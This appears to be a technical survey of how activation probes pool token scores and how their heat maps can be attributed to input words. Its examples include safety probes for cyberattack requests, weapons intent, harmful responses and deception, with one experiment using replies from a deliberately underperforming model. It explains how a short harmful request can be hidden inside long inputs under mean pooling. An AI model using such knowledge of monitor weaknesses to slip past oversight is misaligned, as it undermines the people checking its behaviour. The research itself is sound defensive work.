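Averaging over a long input can hide a short harmful request. Suppose an input has 900,000 tokens, of which 20 belong to a harmful request and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The mean logit is −0.9999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. The maximum is 5 regardless of how much harmless text surrounds the request.

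The maximum has the opposite problem, because every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the alarm threshold by chance, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time, but one of 900,000 tokens almost always does. Real errors cluster, so this calculation overstates the effect.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports both problems in probes for cyberattack requests. The team trained almost all of its probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. It then tested them on long prompts that surrounded a request with code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

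One design, MultiMax, has several heads that each score tokens differently. The probe adds up each head's maximum score, so at most one token per head gets credit. Another design scores many ten-token windows, using learned weights within each, and takes the highest score. The table gives error rates for different combinations of training and reading rules.

| Trained with | Read with | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
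|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Mean | Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Learned weights over the whole text | Same | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights over the whole text | Maximum per head | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum per head | Same | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Ten-token windows | Same | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Ten-token windows | Maximum per head | 1.7% | 1.9% |

Averaging over the whole text made the probes miss most of the attacks. Evaluating a mean-trained probe with a moving average caught nearly all of them but also raised many false alarms. False alarms increased even more on harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, from 8.2% to 75.4%.

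The likely reason is that training with the mean doesn't correct high scores on single tokens or short runs in harmless text when low scores on the other tokens offset them. A maximum or a short moving average then picks out these high scores. Training with the maximum lowers them directly, which fits the drop in false alarms from 44.0% to 7.8%.

However, training and reading a probe with the same rule does not guarantee good results. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads, trained and read this way, raised false alarms on 82.1% of the long harmless prompts. Results for some maximum-based probes also varied greatly between random starting points. The window-trained probe, by contrast, worked well when the team read it with the maximum, perhaps because training on ten-token windows had already suppressed most short bursts in harmless text.

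The same mismatch often occurs with heat maps, when someone trains a probe with mean pooling and then looks for the reddest word, which is the one with the maximum score. The Gemini results show that such a probe can also give high scores to some tokens in harmless text, though the results measure false alarms rather than the accuracy of highlights.

An automated search has also moved towards maxima and windows, as human designers have. It started from learned weights over the whole text and went through about 2,500 probe designs, and both of the designs that the Gemini team selected from it used something like MultiMax.

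### Requiring several windows to agree

If a few high-scoring tokens can decide the result, technical vocabulary can cause a false alarm on a harmless text. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in probes that detect harmful intent involving biological and chemical weapons, in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. Each of their training labels covers a whole exchange between user and assistant, but the probe must score every token while the reply is still being generated.

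He and colleagues use a baseline that averages token scores over 16-token windows and gives the highest-scoring windows most of the weight in training, so it behaves much like a maximum over windows. Their new rule averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows. A second change penalises uneven scores across the suspicious windows of harmless exchanges, to discourage isolated peaks. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well made the results slightly worse. They suggest that harmful evidence can appear in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration.

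The performance measure was an AUROC computed only over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. On biological test sets with Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 65.4% for the baseline to 78.8% with the eight-window rule, and to 82.2% when the penalty was added. On chemical test sets the corresponding figures were 78.9%, 81.0% and 81.7%, a gain no larger than the variation between training runs.

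The eight windows overlap, so they provide less independent support than eight separate windows would. Each token appears in 16 successive windows. If one token scores S and everything around it scores zero, all 16 windows have an average of S/16, so the mean of the best eight is also S/16. The new rule therefore gives an isolated spike the same score as the single best window does. Its advantage must come from longer patterns or from its effect on training. Using windows that don't overlap would more directly require separate pieces of evidence.

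The token-level examples are also mixed. When a novelist asked for names of fictional diseases and mentioned "Neo-Ebola", the baseline flagged the request as harmful but the new probe did not. But most probes, including the new one, flagged strategy advice for a game about spreading a virus.

He and colleagues also wrote 448 innocent prompts that used 64 dangerous-sounding terms in settings such as crossword clues and translations. All the probes and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these prompts. The new probe beat the baseline by 1.5 percentage points of ordinary AUROC with Llama and 2.7 with Qwen3-8B. It therefore relies somewhat less on keywords, but a technical term marked red in its heat map may still be harmless.

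### Maxima within labelled chunks

Alfano and colleagues kept maximum pooling but applied it to shorter chunks of text. Their main probe, trained on more than a million labelled chunks, scores each chunk by its highest token score, and its training loss puts most weight on the highest-scoring tokens. A harmful chunk therefore needs only one high-scoring token, while training on harmless chunks lowers the score of the token most likely to cause a false alarm.

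With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set. The language model Kimi K3, set to the same limit, detected 72.7%. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. Maximum pooling can therefore produce few false alarms on long inputs, at least when the training data include long conversations and training suppresses the highest scores in harmless passages.

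The probe's memory makes these token scores harder to interpret. The probe passes a summary of earlier activations from one token to the next, so each score depends on those activations as well as the current one. In one example, the score climbs over the course of a request until it crosses the threshold. The words that contributed most to the score may come before the token where it crosses.

The memory improves localisation. On the restricted AUROC, the probe with memory scored 0.884 for chunks, compared with 0.835 for a probe that scores each token's activation separately. For whole conversations the difference was much smaller, 0.950 against 0.939.

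An alarm from the probe is good evidence that a conversation is harmful, but weaker evidence that the exact passage is. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in harmful conversations but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless ones. When the team read the flagged chunks, many appeared to be harmful, so part of this difference reflects labelling errors. The rest could come from the probe's memory, from context mixing in the language model or from the similarity of neighbouring passages. The first alarm came inside the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of 2,828 harmful conversations, earlier in 279 and later in 795. The other 168 had no alarm.

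### How much the choice of rule matters

The pooling rule may hardly matter for classifying single sentences. Hazenoot and colleagues found that last-token pooling was best for environmental sentences and the coordinate-wise maximum was best for social and governance sentences, but the margins were small. With Qwen-3-8B, accuracy on environmental sentences was 95.1% for the last token, 94.2% for the mean and 95.0% for the maximum. On social sentences, it was 90.3%, 91.1% and 92.2%, respectively.

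The differences were larger in their ten-sentence paragraphs, where the mean-pooled logit tracked the number of relevant sentences most closely overall. For governance with Qwen-3-8B, the Spearman rank correlation was 0.82 with the mean but only 0.61 with the coordinate-wise maximum, which had been the most accurate rule on validation sentences. The mean's correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.93, and from 0.76 to 0.91 after excluding paragraphs in which none or all of the sentences were relevant. The maximum did slightly better than the mean for social content with Qwen-3-14B (0.86 against 0.85). Still, accuracy on single sentences is a poor basis for choosing a rule to measure how much relevant content a text contains.

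The best pooling rule also depends on what determines the label. In McKenzie et al.'s comparison, the mean and two kinds of weighted average worked best overall, but the maximum and the best window came close on one set of medical dialogues. They suggest that specific words may determine the label in those dialogues, while the whole conversation determines it elsewhere. He et al. tested their eight-window probe on the same collection of high-stakes texts, which average about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 in their weapons data. The probe lost its clear lead on these shorter texts, and on medical transcripts with Llama it scored 79.9%, compared with 88.5% for the mean.

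Pooling can reverse the apparent effect of a change to the text. An experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 287 role-playing replies to train deception probes. The test set had 912 replies to multiple-choice questions, some honest and some from a model deliberately underperforming. Each reply appeared in its original form and in a version reduced to the chosen answer, in the sentence "After considering the question, my answer is …".

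| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original | AUROC, rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The experimenter fitted a separate probe for each rule, so the comparison combines the effects of reading different tokens and learning different weights. Using one set of weights with both rules would separate these effects. The rewriting also removed the reasoning that the labels were based on, and both probes ranked the rewritten replies worse than chance, so neither result is evidence that the probes detected deception. Still, the same edit to the same 912 replies looks like an improvement under one rule and a decline under the other. A heat map or an AUROC from such a probe is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which tokens the probe pooled, and how, in both training and testing.

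## Pooling with learned or score-dependent token weights

Mean pooling weights every token equally, and maximum pooling uses only the highest-scoring token. Softmax pooling and attention probes fall between these two, averaging the token scores with weights that vary. Softmax pooling computes each token's weight from its score, while an attention probe computes it with a separate learned vector. Both did well in the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, with the attention probe slightly ahead on development data and softmax pooling slightly ahead on test data. Their drawback for a token breakdown is that each token has both a weight and a score, and a heat map of either can mislead.

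### Softmax pooling

Softmax pooling computes

z = Σ a_i·s_i, with a_i = e^(s_i/T) / Σ_j e^(s_j/T).

The weights a_i are positive and sum to 1. The constant T, called the temperature, controls how strongly they favour high scores. With T = 1, "The film was dreadful." has a logit of 2.25:

| | The | film | was | dread | ful | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
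| Weight | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Contribution | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.20 |

"Ful" has about half the weight and contributes 61% of the logit. As T falls towards zero, the logit approaches the maximum, 2.8, and as T grows it approaches the mean, 1.0. At T = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, the logit is 1.33 and the weights range only from 0.12 to 0.23. The effect of the temperature depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score changes the weights exactly as halving T does. Training can therefore move a softmax probe towards the maximum by increasing the norm of w.

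Raising a token's score can also lower the logit. The derivative of the logit with respect to s_i is a_i·(1 + (s_i − z)/T), which is negative for any token that scores more than T below the logit. In the example, the contribution of "film" is slightly positive, but slightly raising its score would lower the logit by taking weight away from "dread" and "ful".

Softmax pooling also doesn't fully solve the problem of long inputs. In the earlier case of 900,000 tokens, 20 score 5 and the rest score −1. At T = 1, the 20 harmful tokens together get less than 1% of the weight, because the harmless tokens have tiny individual weights but vastly outnumber them. The logit is −0.95, barely above the −1.00 that mean pooling gives.

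### Weight, value and product

An attention probe learns two vectors, a query q and the usual w:

z = Σ a_i·v_i, with a_i = e^(q·h_i) / Σ_j e^(q·h_j) and v_i = w·h_i + b.

The value v_i is the token score from earlier sections. Softmax pooling is the special case in which q = w/T. EleutherAI starts training with q = 0, so all the weights are equal and the probe begins as mean pooling. A separate query lets the probe give a token a high weight without a high value, or the reverse.

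People display the weight a_i, the value v_i and the product a_i·v_i as a token's "importance", but the three can disagree completely. Consider a text of three tokens with a logit of 0.24:

| Token | Weight | Value | Product | Logit if the pool omits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.12 | 0.51 |

A map of the weights would highlight A, which contributes only 0.06 to the logit. B contributes 0.30 with a sixth of A's weight, and a map of the products would highlight it instead. Only the products add up to the logit, so only they show how it is divided among the tokens. The weights also have no sign, so they don't show that C, which has three times B's weight, counts against the label.

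In the last column, the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Although A's product is positive, omitting A raises the logit because A has 60% of the weight and a below-average value. A token can therefore keep the score low even when its own product is close to zero.

McKenzie and colleagues give a real example in which the weights and values highlight different words. Their probe gives a high value to "jammer" but the highest attention scores to "research" and "purposes", and it classifies the message as low-stakes. They plot both quantities, which is better practice because the weights alone would not show that "jammer" pointed towards high stakes, and the values alone would not explain the low-stakes classification. However, their attention map shows q·h_i before the exponential, where a difference of 2 means a 7.4-fold difference in weight, so the colours understate how concentrated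 the weights are.

### Gradients and several heads

Under mean pooling, gradient times activation equals a token's contribution, apart from its share of the bias. In an attention probe it doesn't, because changing an activation also changes the weights. Gradient times activation is now

a_i·[w·h_i + (v_i − z)(q·h_i)].

The first term in the brackets is the product without its share of the bias. The second is the effect of moving weight towards or away from the token. In the three-token example, suppose b = 0 and the attention scores q·h_i are 1.79, 0 and 1.10, which produce the weights in the table. The formula gives −0.09 for A, 0.30 for B and −0.33 for C. A's result is negative although its product is positive, and the three results sum to −0.12 although the logit is 0.24. If every attention score were higher by 1, the weights and the logit would stay the same, but the result for B would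 rise to 0.58.

Holding the weights fixed while computing the gradient removes the second term and recovers the product. The result is an exact split, but it does not explain why each token received its weight.

Many attention probes have several heads, each with its own query and values. A token's contribution is then the sum of its weight times its value over all heads, and the split of the score across tokens remains exact. Averaging the weights over heads is much less informative. If two heads each give a token a weight of 0.8, but one gives it a value of 2 and the other a value of −2, the token contributes nothing even though its average weight is 0.8.

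*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) studies a sentiment classifier built almost like this, with one multi-head attention layer and a linear output. In its example sentence, both the average and the maximum of the attention weights over heads ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods tested did. All the methods gave "questionable" high importance, but only gradient times input and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered texts, showed that it counted against a positive label.

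EleutherAI's probes also add a learned bias for position, so a token may get a high weight merely because it is near the start or end of the text. With one head, the probes had mixed results against mean pooling on one group of datasets. Probes with eight heads were mostly more accurate than mean pooling, but their weights were more spread out, which made the heat map less selective.

### Training weights to label words

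If the token weights show which words are evidence, they should be high on the words that annotators would mark, even when the classifier was trained only on sentence labels. *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (Rei and Søgaard, 2018) tested this with a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions. One task was to find words that express uncertainty, such as "may", in scientific papers.

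Softmax favours a single word, but a sentence may contain several uncertain words or none. The method therefore uses a sigmoid function to give each word its own score ã_i between 0 and 1, then divides each score by the sum of all the scores in the sentence to get the weights. A word counts as an uncertainty cue if ã_i exceeds 0.5. Two extra training terms push the lowest ã_i in each sentence towards 0 and the highest towards the sentence's label. The second term builds in the classical assumption of multiple-instance learning and ties high weights to the positive class. An ordinary attention probe has no such term, so it can give equally high weights to evidence against the label.

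The weights reached a token F1 of 73.26. F1 combines the share of highlighted words that are correct with the share of true cues found, and a perfect score is 100. A network trained on word labels reached 79.08, and gradients from Rei and Søgaard's network reached 16.18. Most of the gap between weights and gradients comes from the threshold for highlighting a word. On mean average precision (MAP), which measures only how well a method ranks the words, the weights scored 87.86 and the gradients 80.38. A baseline that counted how often words and phrases occurred in uncertain sentences scored 81.78, so recognising keywords is a large part of this task.

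Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, put the same attention layer on top of RoBERTa, a transformer language model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa along with the new layer, so this was not a probe on a frozen model. The results for uncertainty were:

| Method | Sentence F1 | Token F1 | Token MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word scores | – | 1.63 | 14.15 |
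| Rei and Søgaard's network, retested | 84.16 | 72.42 | 87.82 |
| RoBERTa with the same attention layer | 86.25 | 8.45 | 20.04 |
| RoBERTa with sharpened weights | 87.20 | 67.28 | 91.18 |

With RoBERTa, the layer classified sentences slightly better than before but almost stopped locating the cues. In a sentence containing "may" and "seems", it gave every word a score of 0.99. Even its ranking of words by score was close to random, so a better threshold would not have helped much. Bujel and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's attention layers, which had already spread information about the sentence across all its tokens.

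To fix this, Bujel and colleagues raised each ã_i to the power of β before dividing by the sum. With β = 2, "may" and "seems" kept scores of 0.99 and most other words dropped to 0.15 or less, though "not" still had 0.94. Squaring equal weights leaves them equal, so the exponent must have helped by changing what the network learned during training. They chose β from four values after seeing that 2 improved word labelling on development data, so the choice relied on word labels even though the training didn't.

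The improvement was much smaller for grammatical errors, where token F1 rose from 32.16 to 33.31 on one dataset and from 22.92 to 24.35 on another. Random scores gave F1 values of 23.19 and 16.73. Sharper weights seem to help most when a few recognisable words determine the label.

Fine-tuning limits how far these results carry over to probes, because it lets the language model change how it moves information between tokens to suit the classifier. A frozen model can't adapt this way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that attention probes spread their weights evenly, but much stronger evidence that two classifiers can agree on most sentences while one highlights a few words and the other highlights everything.

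### Concentration by design

Frozen models can produce the opposite failure. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise the theme, topic, style and narrative features of simple stories from the activations of small language models. They found softmax pooling "overly specific, often fixating on only a single token". Mean pooling also did poorly, probably because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens. A story's theme is unlikely to be confined to one token, so the concentration seems to come from the pooling rule.

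The rule that worked best "by far" gives token i a weight of p·h_i/n, where p is a learned vector and n is the number of tokens. These weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. A token whose weight and value are both negative raises the logit, but a map of either number alone would show it as lowering the logit. No token's weight depends on the other tokens' activations, so gradient times activation is exactly twice the product of weight and value (leaving out the bias) and ranks the tokens correctly.

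Some designs encourage sparse weights during training. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) describes OutGuard, which detects harmful responses from the activations of models that process both images and text. It computes each token's attention score with a small gated network, in which one learned function of the activation scales another. The training loss penalizes the entropy of the weights, which measures how spread out they are. Another loss term encourages the activations of the highest-weighted tokens to resemble one another and differ from the rest.

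On its main test set with the model LLaVA, OutGuard reached an AUROC of 0.973. Without the gate, the entropy penalty or the similarity term, none of its single-layer classifiers was good enough to pass the selection step. Sparsity helped OutGuard classify responses, but that isn't evidence that the highlighted tokens are the harmful ones. The entropy penalty applies to harmless responses too, so even those get a few strongly weighted tokens. OutGuard also decides by a majority vote over the selected layers (18 for LLaVA), so its decision can't be divided exactly among tokens.

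Other designs keep weight from concentrating on a few tokens. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) uses frozen models and pools first over tokens within each layer, then over layers. One of its probes applies tanh to each attention score, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. One token's weight can therefore be at most e², or about 7.4, times another's. In a 100-token text, no token can have more than 7% of a layer's weight, however decisive it is.

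This probe reached an F1 of 80.49 on toxic prompts with a small Llama model, compared with 73.53 for direct pooling. A more complex design, which runs self-attention over the tokens before pooling them, reached 84.51, but its score is the hardest of the three to break down by token. Its self-attention copies information between positions again, inside the probe, so the vector at position i no longer depends only on h_i.

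### Do attention weights explain anything?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights can explain a classifier's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested classifiers with the same form as an attention probe, but trained together with the BiLSTM that supplied their inputs. They compared the attention weights with the size of the gradient at each input word. On film-review sentences, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was about 0.4. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to 0.69.

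"Attention is not Explanation" changed the attention weights while leaving the activations as they were. For one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" did not change the prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The paper concluded that a heat map of the weights can't establish which words were responsible for a prediction. Diabetes diagnoses were an exception, because a few words in the medical notes were decisive and shuffling the weights changed the positive predictions considerably.

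Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the weights can't be chosen freely, since a trained part of the model computes them. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. For a fairer test, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while using different weights. They found such models, but the weights usually differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts.

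Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights helped a simpler model that saw each word without its context. On long film reviews, the simpler model's F1 was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.700 with the imitators' weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. But on two news datasets, giving the original model equal weights lowered its F1 by less than 0.01. They dropped those datasets because attention that a model doesn't need can't explain its output.

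Later work has not settled whether attention weights explain a model's output. Lopardo and colleagues conclude from a mathematical analysis that gradients and perturbations capture more useful information than attention weights. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect and propose isolating the components of attention that affect the output. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists other fixes, including one that accounts for the size of the vectors as well as their weights.

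For a single attention layer on a frozen model, multiplying each token's weight by its value settles part of the dispute, because the product fully describes the probe's arithmetic and the weight alone does not. Each value is a single number, so no special correction is needed.

Jain and Wallace's concern about context applies here too. With the weights held fixed, as in their gradient test, the gradient of the logit with respect to h_i is a_i·w. Its size is proportional to a_i, so the rank correlation between weights and gradient sizes would be 1 at the level of activations. The low correlations must therefore arise between the words and the activations, which fits their suspicion that the BiLSTM had mixed information from different words. The layers beneath a probe also mix information across words, so the word at a position with a high weight or product may not be the source of the information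 there.

The existence of alternative weights is also a problem for probes, though a smaller one. In the three-token example, weights of 0, 0.19 and 0.81 would give the same logit of 0.24 with no weight on A. But a probe's weights can't be set separately for each text, because the same query has to work for all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's version of the test is therefore the relevant one, and it is easier to run on a frozen model, where only the query and the values can change. It applies the earlier precaution of retraining the probe and trusting only the colours that persist to the products. The comparison should also include a mean-pooled probe. If it classifies just as well, the task didn't require selective weights, and the weights are poor evidence about where the label comes from.

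## Tracing scores from token positions back to input words

Because of context mixing, a high score at a token position may have little to do with the word there. Finding the input words that caused the score requires tracing the computation back through the language model's layers.

### How context mixing works

Before the first layer, the vector at the full stop in "The film was dreadful." represents only a full stop in sixth place. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information between positions in parallel. A head gives a weight to every position up to the current one, computes a vector from the activation at each, and adds the weighted sum of these vectors to the vector at the full stop. If a head puts most of its weight on the token "ful", the vector at the full stop then carries information about "ful" too.

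In the second layer, the heads copy from activations that are already mixtures. The one at "ful" includes information from "dread", so information about "dread" can reach the full stop even if no head in that layer attends to "dread". If routes are distinguished only by the positions they pass through, 4,368 of them lead from "The" to the full stop through 12 layers. You can therefore learn little from one layer's attention weights about where information came from. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) adds that the weights don't fully describe the mixing even within a layer, because the layer's other components also affect it.

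In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much information mixes between token positions in BERT, an older 12-layer model whose attention runs in both directions. They computed each activation's sensitivity to every input token and turned the results into shares. The median share for a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of activations were more sensitive to some other token than to their own.

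Each position does remain linked to its original word, however. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so a token's 10.7% contribution to its own position is about six times an equal share. A linear map could identify the original token from the last layer's activations 93% of the time. Most of the information from other tokens came from close neighbours, although distant tokens gained influence in later layers. A coloured word is therefore often at or near the words that produced its score, at least in a model like BERT.

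These shares describe the whole activation, but a linear probe uses only one direction in it. The activation at a full stop could mostly encode punctuation, while the part the probe uses comes entirely from "dreadful".

Bajwa and Poesio's training data for their deception probe isolate the effect of context. Both texts in a pair contain the same true fact with its last five words removed, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They differ only in the opening instruction, which describes the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other. The probe scores only the fragment, which has the same words in both versions and contains no lie. The mean-pooled probes still separated the two versions perfectly on held-out facts (AUROC 1.000).

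Bajwa and Poesio also show token heat maps for one held-out pair. Before the first layer, the vectors at the scored positions are identical in the two versions, so every difference in colour must come from information that attention copied from the description of the assistant, either directly or through other positions.

Comparing the two maps shows how much the description changes a word's score, which a single map can't show. If a word scored 2.0 in the deceptive version and 1.5 in the honest one, the description would account for the difference of 0.5. The remaining 1.5 could come from the word itself or anything else the two versions share.

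A probe trained this way may also miss deception that is in the wording. On 742 role-playing replies in which the honest and deceptive answers differ, Bajwa and Poesio's best probe had an AUROC of only 0.706. They suggest this is because these replies are further from the training data, and that the small size of their language model may also contribute.

### Errors that only later words reveal

In a causal model, a token's score can't depend on later tokens. A probe for false statements therefore can't mark "Sydney" as the mistake in "Sydney is the capital of Australia", because the activation at "Sydney" is the same as in the true sentence "Sydney is the capital of New South Wales". The score can rise at "Australia" at the earliest. It can rise at "Sydney" in "The capital of Australia is Sydney", but only because the word order is different.

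The rise often comes even later, at the punctuation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the full stop is the earliest position with access to the whole sentence, and cites evidence that punctuation carries information about both truth and sentiment. Tigges and colleagues found that the ratio of the full stops' importance to that of the emotional phrases before them rose from 0.29 to 1.15 as the distance increased from 0 to 22 tokens.

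Information about a multi-piece word tends to collect at its last piece. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes models assembling "unhappiness" from the pieces "un", "h" and "appiness". Attention passes information from the earlier pieces to the last one, where the feed-forward layers retrieve a representation of the whole word. For 23% of multi-piece words, though, the paper's method never recovered the word from the last piece.

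*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in two Llama models, the activation at the last token of a multi-token word or name loses information about that token in the early layers. The paper interprets this as a sign that a meaning for the whole unit is forming. In "Neil Young", a high score at "Young" may therefore reflect the singer rather than the surname or the adjective.

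Dates can show a similar delay. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes to flag names, dates and other details that a model made up. In its example, "born in 2002", only the final token "02" may be wrong. Training therefore starts by penalising the probe's errors on every token of a labelled detail and gradually shifts the penalty to the highest-scoring token.

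*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) tests a contrasting hypothesis, that the first token of a made-up passage carries the stronger signal, using measures based on the model's next-token logits instead of a probe. The two ideas are compatible, since a model's uncertainty may be highest at the start of a made-up passage even if the text becomes wrong only a few tokens later.

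Getting around the causal limit requires changing the activations. *Looking Right is Sometimes Right* (2024) lets tokens attend to later ones in the top layers of Llama2-7B during fine-tuning, which helped with many tasks that label each token. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) instead gives the model the text twice, so each token in the second copy can draw on the entire first copy. This doubles the length of the input and roughly quadruples the attention computation.

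Repeating the text gives each token in the second copy access to the whole sentence, including the words that come after it. A probe would need training on repeated texts to use this method. "Sydney" could then get a high score in the second copy, but so could "is" and "the", because repetition also mixes more information from other words into each token's activations.

### Deleting or replacing words

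The most direct way to test whether a word caused a score is to delete the word, run the language model again and compare the probe's logits before and after. Repeating this for each word gives a signed change in the logit per word. This works for any probe and any pooling rule.

In "The film was dreadful.", which had a logit of 1.0, deleting "dreadful" can't change the scores of the first three tokens (−0.6, 0.1 and −0.1), since they come before it. Suppose that rerunning the model without the word lowers the full stop's score from 1.5 to −0.2. The logit is then −0.2, a drop of 1.2, which includes the word's indirect effect through the full stop. Leaving "dread" and "ful" out of the average without rerunning the model would lower the logit only to 0.23, because the full stop's score would still reflect information from them.

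Deleting each word in turn takes n extra runs for a text of n words. Each run can stop at the probe's layer and reuse the activations before the deleted word. If a review calls a film "dreadful" twice, deleting either one may change the score little because the other remains. Detecting such joint effects requires deleting words in combination, and the number of runs then grows quickly. Testing every pair of words in a 20-word sentence takes 190 runs.

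This method also assumes that the edited text is a fair comparison. Deleting a word can make the sentence ungrammatical, and it shifts all the later words to new positions. Masking a word keeps the positions, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that left-to-right models never learn a token that stands for missing information. Padding tokens and zero vectors are therefore unfamiliar inputs, and the score may change for that reason rather than because evidence is missing. The model in that paper learns to fill in masked tokens, so it has a suitable replacement.

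Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, found that removing articles, commas and other minor tokens consistently lowered models' performance on a general-knowledge test and a long-text test, even when they removed only irrelevant tokens. If deleting a comma changes a probe's score, the model may have lost a place where it stored context, even though the comma itself was not evidence for the label.

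Replacing a word with another of the same kind avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on the replacement. Bajwa and Poesio's pairs do this by swapping "an honest" for "a deceptive" and leaving everything else in place. Changing "dreadful" to "brilliant" measures the effect of reversing the opinion, while changing it to "Polish" comes closer to measuring the effect of removing the opinion.

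### Gradients carried back to the input

Gradients estimate the effect of every input token at once. The input is a text and the probe's logit z. The model runs forward to the probe's layer, and a backward pass then computes the gradient g_k = ∂z/∂x_k for each token k, where x_k is its embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. For a mean-pooled linear probe,

g_k = (1/n) Σ_{i≥k} (∂h_i/∂x_k)ᵀ w.

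The sum covers every position that token k can influence, so a token gets credit for information that ended up elsewhere.

There are several ways to reduce the gradient vector to one number. Its length measures how sensitive the logit is to the token but has no sign. Its dot product with the embedding gives a signed score. Integrated gradients requires a forward and backward pass for each step along its path and, again, a vector that represents missing information.

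Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the length of the gradient and let the user choose what to explain. Let y be the final activation, from which the language model predicts the next token, and let J_t = ∂y/∂x_t contain its derivatives with respect to the embedding of token t. For a chosen direction v, the token's influence is

‖vᵀJ_t‖.

A token's influence is the largest shift in y along v, per unit of change, that a very small change to the token's embedding can cause. One backward pass from v·y gives the influence of every token. In one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

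Liu and colleagues apply this to next-token predictions, not to probes. But v can be any direction, so a user could replace v with the probe's weights w and y with the pooled activation at the probe's layer. The influence scores would then be the lengths of the gradients g_k.

To test their scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. They did this with six models and two datasets, and in 10 of the 12 combinations the best of their three variants significantly outperformed the best older method.

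This advantage may not carry over to probes. The variants that produced it explain the whole distribution over next tokens or how sharply peaked it is, whereas a two-class probe has only one logit. The variant that explains the logit of one chosen token is the closest counterpart to a probe, and it outperformed gradient times embedding in only six of the 12 combinations.

In the same test, integrated gradients had the best average for one Gemma model on translation, but did much worse than gradient times embedding for two other models on the word-prediction dataset. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used gradients to measure how steps in a chain of reasoning influence one another. Plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients gave similar results. Integrated gradients did slightly better but took substantially more computation.

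All these methods assume that the effect of small changes to a word's embedding indicates the effect of the word itself. A small change to the vector for "dreadful" doesn't produce another word, and the estimate may be wrong for a change as large as a real replacement. Integrated gradients covers the larger change, but most points on its path don't correspond to any word either. Liu and colleagues also found high influence scores for the earliest tokens, which they attribute to attention heads that tend to put weight there regardless of content. For long texts, a reasonable compromise is to use gradients to pick a few candidate words, then replace those words and rerun the model.

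### Splitting every activation by input token

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, take a different approach and keep track of each input token's share throughout the model. At every layer they write the activation at position i as

h_i = Σ_{k≤i} h_{i,k} + c_i,

where h_{i,k} is the part that comes from input token k and c_i collects everything that belongs to no particular token, such as the model's own constants.

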